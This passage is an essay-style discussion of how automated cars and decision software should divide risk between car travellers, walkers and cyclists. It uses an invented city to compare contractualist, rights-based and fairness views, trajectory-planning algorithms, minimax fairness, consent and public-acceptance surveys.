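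Endörfer answers the similar charge that ex post contractualism would rule out aviation. In one of his examples, an Amish farmer, Jeb, loses an arm to debris from a plane. Each of the ten million people living under the flight paths has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so injuries are foreseeable. Endörfer argues that if the victims receive enough compensation to make up for their injuries, they no longer have the strongest complaint, and the flights may continue.

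When an activity kills someone, money cannot make up for the death. Endörfer would still allow the activity if banning it would lead to more deaths. We let ambulances run red lights because more people would die if they had to stop, but we would not let them do so to deliver medicine for a cold. If an activity kills people and only makes life more convenient for everyone else, he accepts that we may have to give it up. For example, he suggests that perhaps planes should not fly over homes.

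A rights theorist can accept only part of this. Compensating people for injuries is compatible with rights, though Endörfer agrees that nobody may fire a revolver with five of six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs and then compensate them. But if the larger number of deaths decides the question, the individual's right has no effect on the answer.

### Hansson's fair system of risk-taking

Hansson has a different way to avoid paralysis. He assumes that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be put at risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. What needs explaining is then when we may expose a person to a risk. He starts with a simple rule and revises it four times. We may expose someone to a risk only if:

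1. it is outweighed by a greater benefit to anyone;
2. it is outweighed by a greater benefit to her;
3. it is outweighed by a greater benefit to her, or several people face the same risk as part of a system whose benefits to her outweigh it;
4. it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage;
5. it is part of an *equitable* social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

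Rule 1 is the usual principle of risk analysis, but Hansson rejects it because it lets one person's gain justify another's danger. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and the only available repairman can stop the leak but has a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion just afterwards. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so we would expect ten deaths. Adding up the harm favours sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

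Rule 2, by contrast, forbids too much. A pedestrian gains nothing from most of the drivers who pass her, so she could stop all traffic. Rule 3 allows traffic, because each driver accepts the danger from the others in return for being free to drive. But it only lets people exchange risks of the same kind. A factory near your home might endanger you while making products that only other people buy, and those people might be endangered by a distant factory whose products you buy. Rule 4 permits these indirect exchanges. However, it would also permit a society in which one class is protected while another does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds that each person must get a fair share of the advantages.

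A company therefore has to show that a risk is worth taking overall and also justify exposing each particular person to it.

The city's existing traffic probably passes Hansson's test. People who never travel by car still depend on deliveries, buses and ambulances, and everyone has the same chance of dying on the road. The open design makes walkers and cyclists less safe and gives them no obvious benefit in return. But Hansson's rule applies to the whole system of risk-taking, and walkers may still be better off with cars and a yearly risk of 25 in 100,000 than in a city without motor traffic. His example of the two classes suggests the requirement of advantage is easy to meet in this way. The open design is much more likely to fail the requirement of fairness, because car travellers get the whole reduction in deaths, and the cautious design would give them most of it without making anyone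 else less safe.

The result is different for people who both walk and drive. Suppose each resident's risk depends on the share of their travel that is by car. Residents are safer with the open design than with no automated cars if that share is above about 73 percent, and safer than with the cautious design if it is above 88 percent. Since Hansson allows exchanges of different kinds of benefit, the city could also try to make the open design fairer by spending money on things that walkers and cyclists use.

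The rule's main weakness is that its result depends so much on what counts as one system. A company could include all of modern transport and its benefits, while a cyclist could argue that the system is only the fleet of automated cars. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and says it needs more detail. The rule also makes no exception for very large losses, such as those in the version of the city with nine million car travellers and no cautious design. Most people would presumably think that losses on that scale override the walkers' right, but they would need another principle to justify that view.

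### Killing, redirecting and using

Rights theorists usually hold that how people die matters, as well as how many. Kauppinen notes in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that people commonly believe you may let someone die rather than risk your own life, but may not kill a bystander to save yourself. A company that sells the open design kills at least 15 people a year who would otherwise have lived. If it stays out of the market, it only allows human drivers to go on killing people. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore counts against selling the cars.

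Unlike the company, the regulator doesn't put any cars on the road itself, and it allows some deaths whether it licenses human drivers, automated cars or both. A car traveller who dies because the regulator refused to approve automated cars might reasonably say that it let her die, just as it would have let a cyclist die by approving them. So the same deployment could be harder for the company to justify than for the regulator.

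The distinction between creating a threat and redirecting one comes from thought experiments that Lawlor (2021) discusses in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto another track, where it will kill one. Many people think the bystander may do this, but far fewer think a surgeon may kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. One explanation is that the bystander redirects an existing danger, while the surgeon creates a new one.

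Deploying the open design is not much like turning the trolley, because it removes the dangers of drunk and tired drivers but adds the danger of software errors. Those errors may kill people whom the replaced drivers never endangered. A change to cars already on the road can be closer to redirecting an existing danger. Suppose a company makes its cars brake less sharply, so that other vehicles hit them from behind less often but the cars hit more pedestrians. The total danger may fall while some of it moves from passengers to pedestrians. But the company still can't claim to be a bystander, because it built the cars.

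Another possible explanation of the trolley cases is that the surgeon uses the patient as a means. Thomson imagined stopping the trolley by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path, which works only because his body stops the trolley. When the bystander turns the trolley onto the other track, the person there dies as a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if that track were empty. Harm to the walkers and cyclists in the city is also a side effect, since the car travellers would lose nothing if every walker and cyclist escaped harm. An exception might be a company that tests immature cars in traffic because it needs encounters with pedestrians to improve its software. It uses people's exposure to danger as a means, even though it does not need anyone to die.

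So a company that shifts statistical risk usually creates a new threat, with deaths as a side effect. That is harder to justify than turning the trolley but easier than pushing the man off the bridge. The company still needs a strong enough reason to cause those deaths, and it matters whether it could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Saving three lives a year overall is a weak reason to choose the open design over the cautious one when that kills at least 15 people who would have lived. Wishing the deaths would not happen doesn't excuse the company, just as it wouldn't excuse the man who played roulette for a slice of toast.

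### Responsibility for the danger

Kauppinen thinks an assessor should also ask who created the danger. He considers cases where a driver can no longer avoid a crash but can still affect who is hit. In one, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of Ricky's truck. Ricky can save them only by swerving onto the footpath, where she would endanger Sven, who is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not swerve, even though she could save more people that way. In his view, the students do not deserve to die, but because they acted recklessly, they have lost the right not to have the danger directed at them. He calls such people *liable* to the harm.

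On his account, people are liable if they voluntarily did something they could have known might create such a situation, and could reasonably have avoided doing it. If the three runners had been in a marathon and had followed misleading signs off the course, they would not be liable, because they could not have known of the danger. The driver should then choose the path that endangers fewer people.

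Kauppinen applies the same reasoning to passengers. Jerry maintains his automated car well, but through freak circumstances it leaves the road and heads for Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or drive into a ravine, which would probably kill Jerry. Jerry has done nothing blameworthy, but unlike Janey, he chose to use a heavy, fast-moving machine near other people. Kauppinen concludes that the software should normally direct more of the risk towards Jerry. Since Jerry's liability is low, the software could even choose at random, perhaps with a four-in-five chance of endangering him and a one-in-five chance of endangering Janey.

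The principle also counts against the open design, which moves risk from people who bring cars onto the road to people who don't. It gives an assessor a reason to count a walker's death more heavily than a car traveller's, even if walkers are no worse off. Kauppinen does not say how much more heavily, and he thinks careful users are only slightly liable. But any weight above 1.2 is enough to favour the cautious design.

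Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object that someone whose automated car crashes did nothing different from any other user and was just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may free the user from blame without making it fair for an innocent person to bear the harm. A more serious difficulty is that Kauppinen's test depends on what people can foresee. Under the open design, a walker or cyclist has a one-in-4,000 chance each year of dying under a car. If each of those 25 deaths involves one traveller's car, a car traveller has about a one-in-36,000 chance each year of being in the car that kills someone. Going for a walk is therefore more likely to end in such a crash than going for a drive. To hold only the traveller responsible, Kauppinen has to rely on the traveller having brought the dangerous machine. That may be a good reason, but it is weaker when the traveller cannot walk far and has no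 other way to get around. On Kauppinen's own account, such a person may not be liable at all.

Another problem is that it would be very hard for cars to distinguish reckless runners from lost ones. Kauppinen admits this and suggests that people might have to take over the driving where pedestrians are common. He expects this would cause more accidents in total but spare some innocent people.

### Safe spaces

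Lawlor proposes that an automated car that cannot stop in time should stay in its lane and brake, and should swerve only if this puts nobody else at risk. This rule does not require the car to judge anyone's responsibility. He imagines seven people waiting to cross a road. One judges the traffic correctly and runs safely to the far lane. Five follow her too late, and one stays on the pavement. An approaching car can hit the five, swerve right and hit the first runner, or swerve left and hit the person on the pavement. Lawlor thinks it should brake and hit the five.

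His reason is that pavements, crossings, traffic islands and the far side of the road, if it is clear, should count as safe spaces. If cars swerved to save the larger number, five careless people could get a careful one killed just by following her. The rule would apply even if a strong wind had blown two people into the road, because the person still on the pavement is where she ought to be. It does not require a car to protect people in safe spaces from every danger, for instance by blocking another vehicle that is about to mount the pavement.

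Lawlor also treats the car as a safe space for its passengers, so he thinks it should not drive off a cliff to save pedestrians who have run into the road. Lawlor and Kauppinen seem to disagree about Jerry's case, where the car is heading for someone in a park. Kauppinen thinks Jerry has taken on some responsibility by using the car, while Lawlor regards a passenger as doing nothing wrong.

One objection is that everyone would be safer if cars minimised deaths, so wanting anything else would be irrational. Lawlor replies that even if people were safer on average, careful pedestrians might not be. Under his rule, careful pedestrians would have more control over their own safety, and others would have more reason to be careful. He adds that accepting a moral limit that goes against your own interests is not irrational. For example, a patient who needs a new heart can still oppose killing people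 for their organs.

But following the rule can greatly increase the expected number of deaths. In another of Lawlor's cases, a truck appears in front of a car with five passengers. If the car stays in its lane, each passenger has a 36 percent chance of dying, so we would expect 1.8 deaths. If it swerves, a pedestrian on the pavement has a 1 percent chance of dying. Lawlor would not let the car swerve, although the expected number of deaths is 180 times higher if it doesn't. Even someone 30 times as likely to be the pedestrian as to be a passenger would be safer if cars swerved in this situation.

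He defends this by comparing it to a case in which a surgeon could save five patients by performing a procedure on a healthy man without his consent. The procedure has a 1 percent chance of killing the man, and most people would agree that the surgeon may not perform it. But the surgeon needs the man's body to save the others, while the car would save its passengers just as well if the pavement were empty. The example therefore supports a rule against using people without their consent more than a rule against exposing them to a small risk as a side effect. Lawlor acknowledges that the cases differ, but thinks his opponents must show why the differences matter.

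Lawlor would allow a car to impose a negligible risk on people in safe spaces. He says a negligible chance of death must be far below 1 percent but gives no exact threshold, which makes his rule hard to apply to a whole fleet. Under the open design, each walker or cyclist faces an extra yearly risk of 0.015 percent, spread over thousands of encounters with cars. The risk from each encounter might count as negligible even if the year's total did not, so Lawlor would need the kind of threshold that Nozick could not find.

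## Looking for a design that shifts less risk

A company can call a shift in risk necessary only after comparing its design with others it could have built. The open design saves 35 lives a year but puts walkers and cyclists in more danger. The cautious design saves 32 without the extra danger, so the makers of the open design could justify shifting the risk only by the three more lives it saves on balance. The makers of early airbags could have called some danger to children unavoidable, until less forceful bags greatly reduced it.

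### Ranking the three options

| View | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every death equally | Open | Cautious | No automated cars |
| Count a walker's or cyclist's death as 2 | Cautious | Open | No automated cars |
| Count a walker's or cyclist's death as 5 | Cautious | No automated cars | Open |
| Ex ante contractualism | Cautious | No automated cars | Open |
| Ex post contractualism, with numbers breaking ties | Open | Cautious | No automated cars |
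| Equal risk for everyone, whatever the total | No automated cars | Cautious | Open |

Rights-based views are harder to put in a table because they mostly sort options into permissible and impermissible. Hansson's fair system of risk-taking would probably permit the cautious design and the present traffic but not the open design. A rights theorist has a good reason to choose the cautious design, since it prevents 32 deaths that the present traffic causes.

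Nearly all of these views prefer the cautious design to no automated cars, so they mainly disagree about whether to go further and choose the open design. An assessor who leaves the cautious design out of the comparison can therefore make the wrong decision by their own standards. Someone who gives a walker's death twice the weight of a car traveller's would approve the open design if the only alternative were no automated cars, but would reject it if the cautious design were also an option.

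The cautious design also has to be available. Suppose it needs another year of work. Keeping all automated cars off the road until then would mean 35 more deaths overall than using the open design for that year, although 15 fewer walkers and cyclists would die. The city might avoid many of these extra deaths by allowing the open design only on motorways, where almost nobody walks or cycles, until the cautious one is ready.

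### Dividing risk in ordinary traffic

A car can shift risk from one road user to another by moving half a metre to the left. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) showed people in Germany an automated car driving between two other road users and asked them to choose its position on a scale of 99 steps. A collision was least likely if the car stayed in the middle, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The 1,807 people who passed a comprehension check tended to move the car away from whichever vehicle had more people in it, by about two steps for each additional passenger. They accepted a somewhat higher chance of a crash to make it less likely that a crash would kill many people. They did much the same when asked to imagine riding in the automated car. They also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it.

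Engineers can write such preferences into the software that plans a car's path. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that works in four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on each path. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1.
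2. It sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better path exists. For example, the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too dangerous.
3. It gives each remaining path a cost, which depends on risk, comfort and progress towards the destination.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost for a moment and then starts again.

The harm estimate depends on the speeds and masses of the road users, the angle and place of impact, and whether a person has a vehicle around them. It leaves out age and sex. The cost of the risk on a path is

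risk cost = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*D* + *w*₃*M* − *w*₁*P*

Here *A* is the average risk per road user, *D* is the average difference in risk between any two of them, and *M* reflects the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. *P* discounts risk to people who are partly responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule. Risk to drivers also gets a small discount because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ determine how much each consideration counts, so the formula combines adding up harms, equality and concern for the worst-off person.

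Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights in the formula, and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group. The car faced about as much risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced considerably less. They still faced more risk than the car's occupants, because a collision hurts them more. The harm from simulated crashes showed a similar pattern overall, but there were few crashes, and other road users as a whole suffered about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues left out the discount for responsibility because the other road users in the simulations never reacted to the automated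 car.

More recent simulations give an idea of how much safety a car's occupants would have to give up. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that earlier planners, including Geisslinger and colleagues', estimate all risks from the automated car's position. A driver with the automated car in a blind spot knows much less about what it will do next, and the same collision can be minor for one vehicle's occupants and severe for the other's. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore built a planner that also estimates risk from each of the other road users' perspectives. It can minimise the automated car's own risk, the other road users' risk, or the average of the two.

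They tested it in 683 scenarios with intersections, merging lanes and highways. Compared with minimising only its own risk, minimising the average raised the automated car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The combined risk was sometimes lower and never higher. Considering only other people was the worst setting overall, because it put so much risk on the automated car. In these scenarios, moderate concern for others did not increase the total risk, whereas the city's cautious design leads to three more deaths a year. But the percentages are not forecasts of deaths. Part of the measured risk reflects how uncertain other drivers are about the automated car, and the results may not carry over to streets full of pedestrians.

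Engineers can also train software to drive within a limit on risk, rather than have it weigh risk against progress on each path. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, do this with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Their software learns to drive as well as it can while keeping a running total of ethical risk, based on the measure by Geisslinger and colleagues, below a set level. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the training repeats them more often. Li and Okhrin report less ethical risk than with other methods and no loss in driving performance. A single limit on combined risk could still allow one group's risk to rise while another's falls, so protecting cyclists in particular would require a separate limit for them.

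### Protecting the worst-off group

Triage and moderation software has no lane to choose, but its makers can still influence which groups suffer most from its errors. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a small group with unusual data may do badly. *Minimax fairness* instead makes the highest error rate of any group as low as possible. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, achieve this with repeated training:

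1. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. Train a model to minimise the weighted error.
3. Increase the weight of every group, with the largest increases for groups that have the highest error rates.
4. Train a new model with the new weights, and repeat many times.
5. For each new case, pick one of the trained models at random and use its prediction.

Diana and colleagues prove that the method can get as close as we like to the minimax result if step 2 always finds the best model. Step 2 usually can't do that for yes-or-no predictions, so in those cases the method is a good approximation without a guarantee. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents a software toolkit for fairness, points out that some models are already minimax optimal after ordinary training, so the method makes no difference to them.

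The minimax rule, applied to yearly risks in the city, excludes the open design, as Rawls's rule did. It doesn't separate the other two options, because the highest risk is 10 in 100,000 under both. Diana and colleagues have a second method that avoids such ties by minimising the total error while keeping every group's error rate at or below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10 in 100,000, the city would choose the cautious design, which has the lower total of the two options that meet it.

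A limit can also be less strict. Suppose the city could use the open design for some journeys and the cautious one for the rest, and deaths changed in proportion. With a limit of 15 in 100,000, it could use the open design for a third of journeys, and 52 car travellers and 15 walkers and cyclists would die, 67 people in total. For each additional death the limit allows among walkers and cyclists, 1.2 fewer car travellers die, so the two designs tie when a walker's or cyclist's death has 1.2 times the weight of a car traveller's. But a limit is easier to justify than a weight, because the city can set it at the risk people would face without automated cars.

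Diana and colleagues tested limits on how often software can wrongly predict that members of any one group will reoffend. They used arrest data from Broward County, Florida, which researchers often use to test such software. When the software minimised only its total error, it wrongly predicted reoffending for about 37 percent of the people in the worst-affected group who did not reoffend. Diana and colleagues could reduce this to 5 percent by accepting a total error of 39 percent. Eliminating these wrong predictions altogether raised the total error to 44 percent. A social media company could similarly limit the share of any one group's harmless posts that its software deletes.

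Like crash rates, limits on error rates are hardest to check for small groups. Halving the possible gap between a group's measured and true error rates takes about four times as much data.

### Making everyone equally badly off

Many fairness methods aim for equal error rates instead of low ones. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that software can meet this aim by treating one group worse without treating any other group better. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. The city of Jackson, Mississippi, did this when it closed its public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

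Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine software that predicts who will get lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it finds 80 percent of future cancers in Black patients and 90 percent in white patients. Its makers could find more of the cancers in Black patients by setting the software to flag them in doubtful cases, though this would lead to some unnecessary scans. If this raised the rate to 85 percent and going further would cause too many false alarms, the makers could still make the rates equal by lowering the one for white patients to 85 percent. The software would then miss 50 more of every 1,000 white patients who will get cancer, and no Black patient would be better off.

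This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the fairness rule. Changing doubtful predictions in both groups, downwards in one and upwards in the other, often reduces accuracy less than changing predictions the software is more confident in to help the worse-off group. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits. Developers may not notice it, because they often report only the gap between groups.

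In the Broward County data, requiring equal error rates made every group worse off. Under the minimax method, the worst-off group's error rate was about 32.5 percent, and other groups' rates were as low as 29.5 percent. When Diana and colleagues instead required equal rates, every group's rate was between 38 and 39 percent.

The cost formula for automated cars could have a similar effect. Suppose a car can take one of two paths past a cyclist. On the first, its occupant faces a risk of 1 in a million and the cyclist 4 in a million. On the second, both face 5 in a million. If the paths are otherwise alike and the formula gives equal weight to the average risk and the difference between the two risks, the first path's total is 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 and the second's is 5 + 0 = 5. The car would take the second path because its total is lower, although it is more dangerous for both people.

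Mittelstadt and colleagues propose to *level up* instead, by requiring the software to meet a minimum standard for every group, such as finding a minimum share of cancers. Worsening the results for white patients would not help the software meet this requirement. Levelling up usually reduces accuracy more than levelling down does for the same degree of equality, and a hospital would have to pay for the extra scans. Better data or easier access to care might reduce these drawbacks.

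They accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. If places at a university are limited, for instance, removing an unfair advantage from one group makes room for others. A developer could also make a model worse on purpose, so that nobody will buy it until it works for everyone. But finding a cancer in one patient does not normally prevent doctors from finding one in another, and making a car safer for one person need not make it more dangerous for anyone else.

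### Setting several limits

A company could set limits on a car's whole design as well as on its error rates. In Koopman's view, engineers who optimise a single score allow gains in one group's safety to offset losses in another's. If preventing a passenger's death improved the score enough, the company could let the car ignore some red lights without making its overall score worse. Koopman prefers what the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*, in which a design has to be good enough in every respect that matters. An automated car should cause no more harm overall than human drivers do, follow the rules of the road, and cause no substantive rise in risk for any identifiable group of road users. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes making this approach part of the engineering definition of safety, while accepting that some of these limits could reduce the total benefit.

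The city's open design fails Koopman's requirement about identifiable groups, and the cautious design passes. A design that led to 89 deaths among car travellers and 10 among walkers and cyclists might also pass, because it would cause less harm than human drivers and leave no group worse off. Yet 31 more people would die each year than with the cautious design. Koopman allows further improvement but does not require it. It would be better to discard every design that breaks a limit and then choose the one with the fewest deaths.

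Someone also has to decide how strict each limit should be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 European Commission report that recommends that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. It also suggests that automated cars should help reduce existing inequalities in risk. Even under the cautious design, walkers and cyclists would face more than one and a half times a car traveller's risk. A city that followed the stronger recommendation might prefer a design that made walking and cycling safer too, even if it saved slightly fewer car travellers.

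### Emergencies and ordinary cars

Automated cars can also shift risk onto people in conventional cars. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, the business ethicist Berkey imagines an automated SUV with one occupant on a country road. A small car with two people in it has stopped across the SUV's lane, and a truck is approaching in the other lane. The SUV can do one of three things.

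| Manoeuvre | Main risk to the SUV's occupant | Main risk to others | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 10 percent chance of a moderately serious injury | Passenger in the stopped car almost certainly dies | About 1 |
| Swerve into a wall | 30 percent chance of serious injury, 2 percent chance of death | None | 0.02 |
| Cross the other lane | 10 percent chance of a minor injury | Truck probably swerves, with a 63 percent chance of killing both people in the stopped car | About 1.3 |

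If a company programmed the SUV to protect its occupant above all, the SUV would cross the other lane, which is the deadliest choice. Koopman and Widen's rule against endangering new people forbids that manoeuvre, because the truck driver is safe unless the SUV crosses the road. The rule would allow but not require the SUV to swerve into the wall, so the company would still need another reason to program it to do that rather than stay in its lane. Like Lawlor's rule about safe spaces, the rule could also increase total deaths. It also doesn't address the danger from a car whose sensors often miss wheelchairs, which comes from a failure to recognise people and not from a choice of manoeuvre.

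Berkey argues that companies should distribute the risks of the road as equally as possible unless there is a compelling moral reason not to. Reducing total harm is such a reason and takes priority over equality, so the principle does not favour levelling down. Like Kauppinen, however, he suspects that people who bring the danger to the road should bear more of it than walkers and cyclists. It might therefore be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to protect several occupants. Berkey does not say how many extra deaths would be justified to protect walkers and cyclists, so his principle could support either of the city's designs.

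Berkey is particularly concerned about people who can't afford an automated car. These cars will probably be expensive at first, so if companies program them to favour their occupants, people with less money will bear more of the risk. He imagines that automated cars have 70 percent fewer accidents than conventional ones, but that when the two kinds collide, people in the conventional cars die five times as often. A company could reply that everyone is still safer than before, so nobody has grounds to object. Berkey agrees that we should accept such cars if the only alternative were today's traffic, but he doubts that it is, since companies could program the cars to spread the risk more evenly.

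That alternative exists only if people will buy the fairer cars. Berkey cites a 2016 American survey in which most people preferred to buy automated cars that put their occupants first. He thinks buyers would accept a more even division of risk if they understood that the cars were still much safer than driving themselves. Respondents to Krügel and Uhl's survey said they would take on some risk for others, though they were not spending their own money on a car. Berkey also believes that every company has a duty not to be the first to sell cars that systematically favour their occupants, but that if one does so, it is probably permissible for the others to follow. A regulator could prevent this by setting the same limits for every manufacturer.

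## Consent, public acceptance and compensation

Suppose the invented city chooses the open design, either because the cautious one takes too long to build or because the open one saves three more lives. Walkers and cyclists then face an extra yearly risk of 15 in 100,000. The city could still try to make that risk acceptable to them by getting their agreement or paying them.

### Who has agreed to the risk?

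People give *actual consent* to a risk if they know roughly how large it is, could reasonably refuse it, and show that they accept it. Someone who orders a robotaxi comes fairly close. A pedestrian who crosses in front of it has not consented, even if she went out knowing that such cars were on the road, because she might have to stay at home to avoid them. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume rejected the similar argument that people consent to a government by living under it. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who doesn't accept the captain's authority just by not jumping into the sea.

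Staying off a social media platform is easier, and users do accept its terms of service. But joining to keep in touch with relatives does not mean a user has agreed to let software delete her harmless posts more often than other people's, especially if nobody has told her it does.

*Hypothetical consent* is what people would agree to under certain conditions, such as not knowing whether they drive or cycle. It can help show that a policy is fair, but the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. A cyclist can still reject the argument that the policy is fair.

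A city gives *collective consent* when it decides by a vote or through an elected council. This avoids the stalemate that Hansson feared if everyone had a veto, but car travellers outnumber walkers and cyclists by nine to one and could vote to put them in danger. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* sets a stricter condition, under which people count as consenting to a risk only if the risk is well understood and their society is fair. If many of the city's walkers walk because they cannot afford a car, the vote is weak evidence that they consented.

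### Agreement between people with different moral views

In *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, Brändle and Schmidt (2021) look for a collective decision that even the outvoted could accept. They start from the fact that thoughtful people in a free society hold conflicting moral and religious views, which John Rawls called *reasonable pluralism*. They argue that a government should not base rules for automated cars on any one of these views, such as utilitarianism, because the rules affect everyone's right to life. A bargain between the camps would also not be enough, because it might collapse as soon as one side gained power.

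They propose that a society justify its rules by a method Rawls called *full reflective equilibrium*:

1. Find out which relevant beliefs all reasonable citizens already share, using sources such as existing law, philosophy and surveys.
2. Try to fit these beliefs together and see where they conflict. For example, a right to mobility may conflict with the belief that nobody may impose a serious health risk on others.
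3. Work out different ways to resolve the conflicts, treating every belief as open to revision.
4. Choose the most plausible set of beliefs that results, and reconsider it when new arguments or experiences come up.

In the city, this method could support choosing the cautious design over having no automated cars, because the cautious design is better according to nearly all the moral views considered so far, though for different reasons. Rawls called this kind of agreement an *overlapping consensus*. There is no such agreement on the open design.

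Brändle and Schmidt recognise that a society may share too few beliefs to agree on how automated cars should distribute risk. As a stopgap, it could hold the cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers. They find this unsatisfying because some of those rules are hard to turn into software, and because machines could follow better rules than people can. The stopgap would also not address the city's problem, since every car could obey the rules for human drivers while the fleet as a whole killed 15 more walkers and cyclists a year. A society might also ban automated cars, for instance because engineers could not ensure that software trained on data followed the values people had agreed on.

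The method is least helpful when people share the same beliefs but give them different weight. Nearly everyone in the city might agree that total deaths matter and that walkers deserve protection, but they could still disagree about whether a walker's death should count more than 1.2 times as much as a car traveller's. The choice between the two designs depends on that answer. Brändle and Schmidt suggest more empirical research into how people weigh their beliefs, which could measure the disagreement but would not show which weighting is right.

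### How safe does the public want automated cars to be?

Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Some rated the risks of human driving and others the risks of automated driving, at death rates ranging from one in 1,000 people a year to one in 10 million. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, added a survey of 549 people in South Korea. They estimated the death rates that equal shares of the two groups would accept, then divided the rate for human drivers by the rate for automated cars. The ratio averaged 4.7 in China and 5.5 in South Korea. They concluded that people implicitly want automated cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

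These answers are an uncertain guide to what people will tolerate. Half of the South Korean respondents said they would accept about 1 death per 100,000 people a year from human driving, but South Koreans kept driving even though the actual rate was 8.5.

Distrust seems to explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi as safe as the average human driver. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who imagined a self-driving taxi rated their trust at 5.4 and the acceptability of the risk at 4.7. The ratings for a taxi with a human driver were 6.4 and 5.4. The students also feared the self-driving taxi more, but their lower trust, not their fear, accounted for their lower acceptance of the risk. In a later survey, 120 South Koreans were asked about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They found its risk as acceptable as another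 group found the risk of an ordinary taxi. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found in *How safe is safe enough?* that people overestimate how safely they drive, and that those who think they are safer drivers want automated cars to be safer too.

British research suggests a less demanding threshold. *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a survey by the consultancy DG Cities in which 3.7 percent of respondents were willing to use an automated car slightly less safe than a careful and competent driver. The figure rose to 36.8 percent for a car just as safe, 56.5 percent for one slightly safer, and about three-quarters for one much safer. Public attitudes can also change. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation* that American drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and privately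 owned automated cars between 2019 and 2025.

A demand for greater safety overall does not protect any particular group. To be four or five times as safe as human drivers, the city's automated cars would have to reduce deaths from 100 a year to between 20 and 25. Both designs fall far short of this, but a design that killed 20 pedestrians and cyclists a year and nobody in cars would meet the standard, even though it doubled the danger to people outside cars.

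The views of people outside the cars would be more useful. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than drivers did. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its workshops with 84 drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, most drivers thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent. None of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed, and some said they felt unsafe in their own neighbourhoods. People like them might welcome automated cars in the hope of safer streets, but that would not be consent to the open design, which would make their streets more dangerous.

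### Dividing risk between occupants and others

In 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan reported six online surveys about cars that could save pedestrians only by killing their own passengers. Respondents' moral approval of sacrificing the passengers rose with the number of pedestrians saved, which ranged from 1 to 100. It rose even when they imagined themselves or a relative in the car, though their approval was then much weaker. They wanted other people to buy cars that would sacrifice passengers to save more pedestrians, but preferred to ride in cars that always protected their passengers. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan called this the *social dilemma* of automated vehicles.

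People seem more generous when nobody is certain to die. In Krügel and Uhl's German survey, described earlier, people who imagined riding in the automated car accepted, on average, a little extra risk for the sake of others. In a follow-up with 108 participants, nearly all knew which position was safest for the automated car. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which people were asked to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but their choices depended on how likely they thought each side was to be hurt.

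None of these people was in real danger. The results are also less encouraging when people can intervene. In *Willingness to take responsibility*, participants could take control of an automated car from its software. They did so more often when the car was about to sacrifice the driver than when it was about to sacrifice pedestrians. These scenarios were also imaginary, but the results suggest that some people who approve of a fair rule would override it when it put them at risk.

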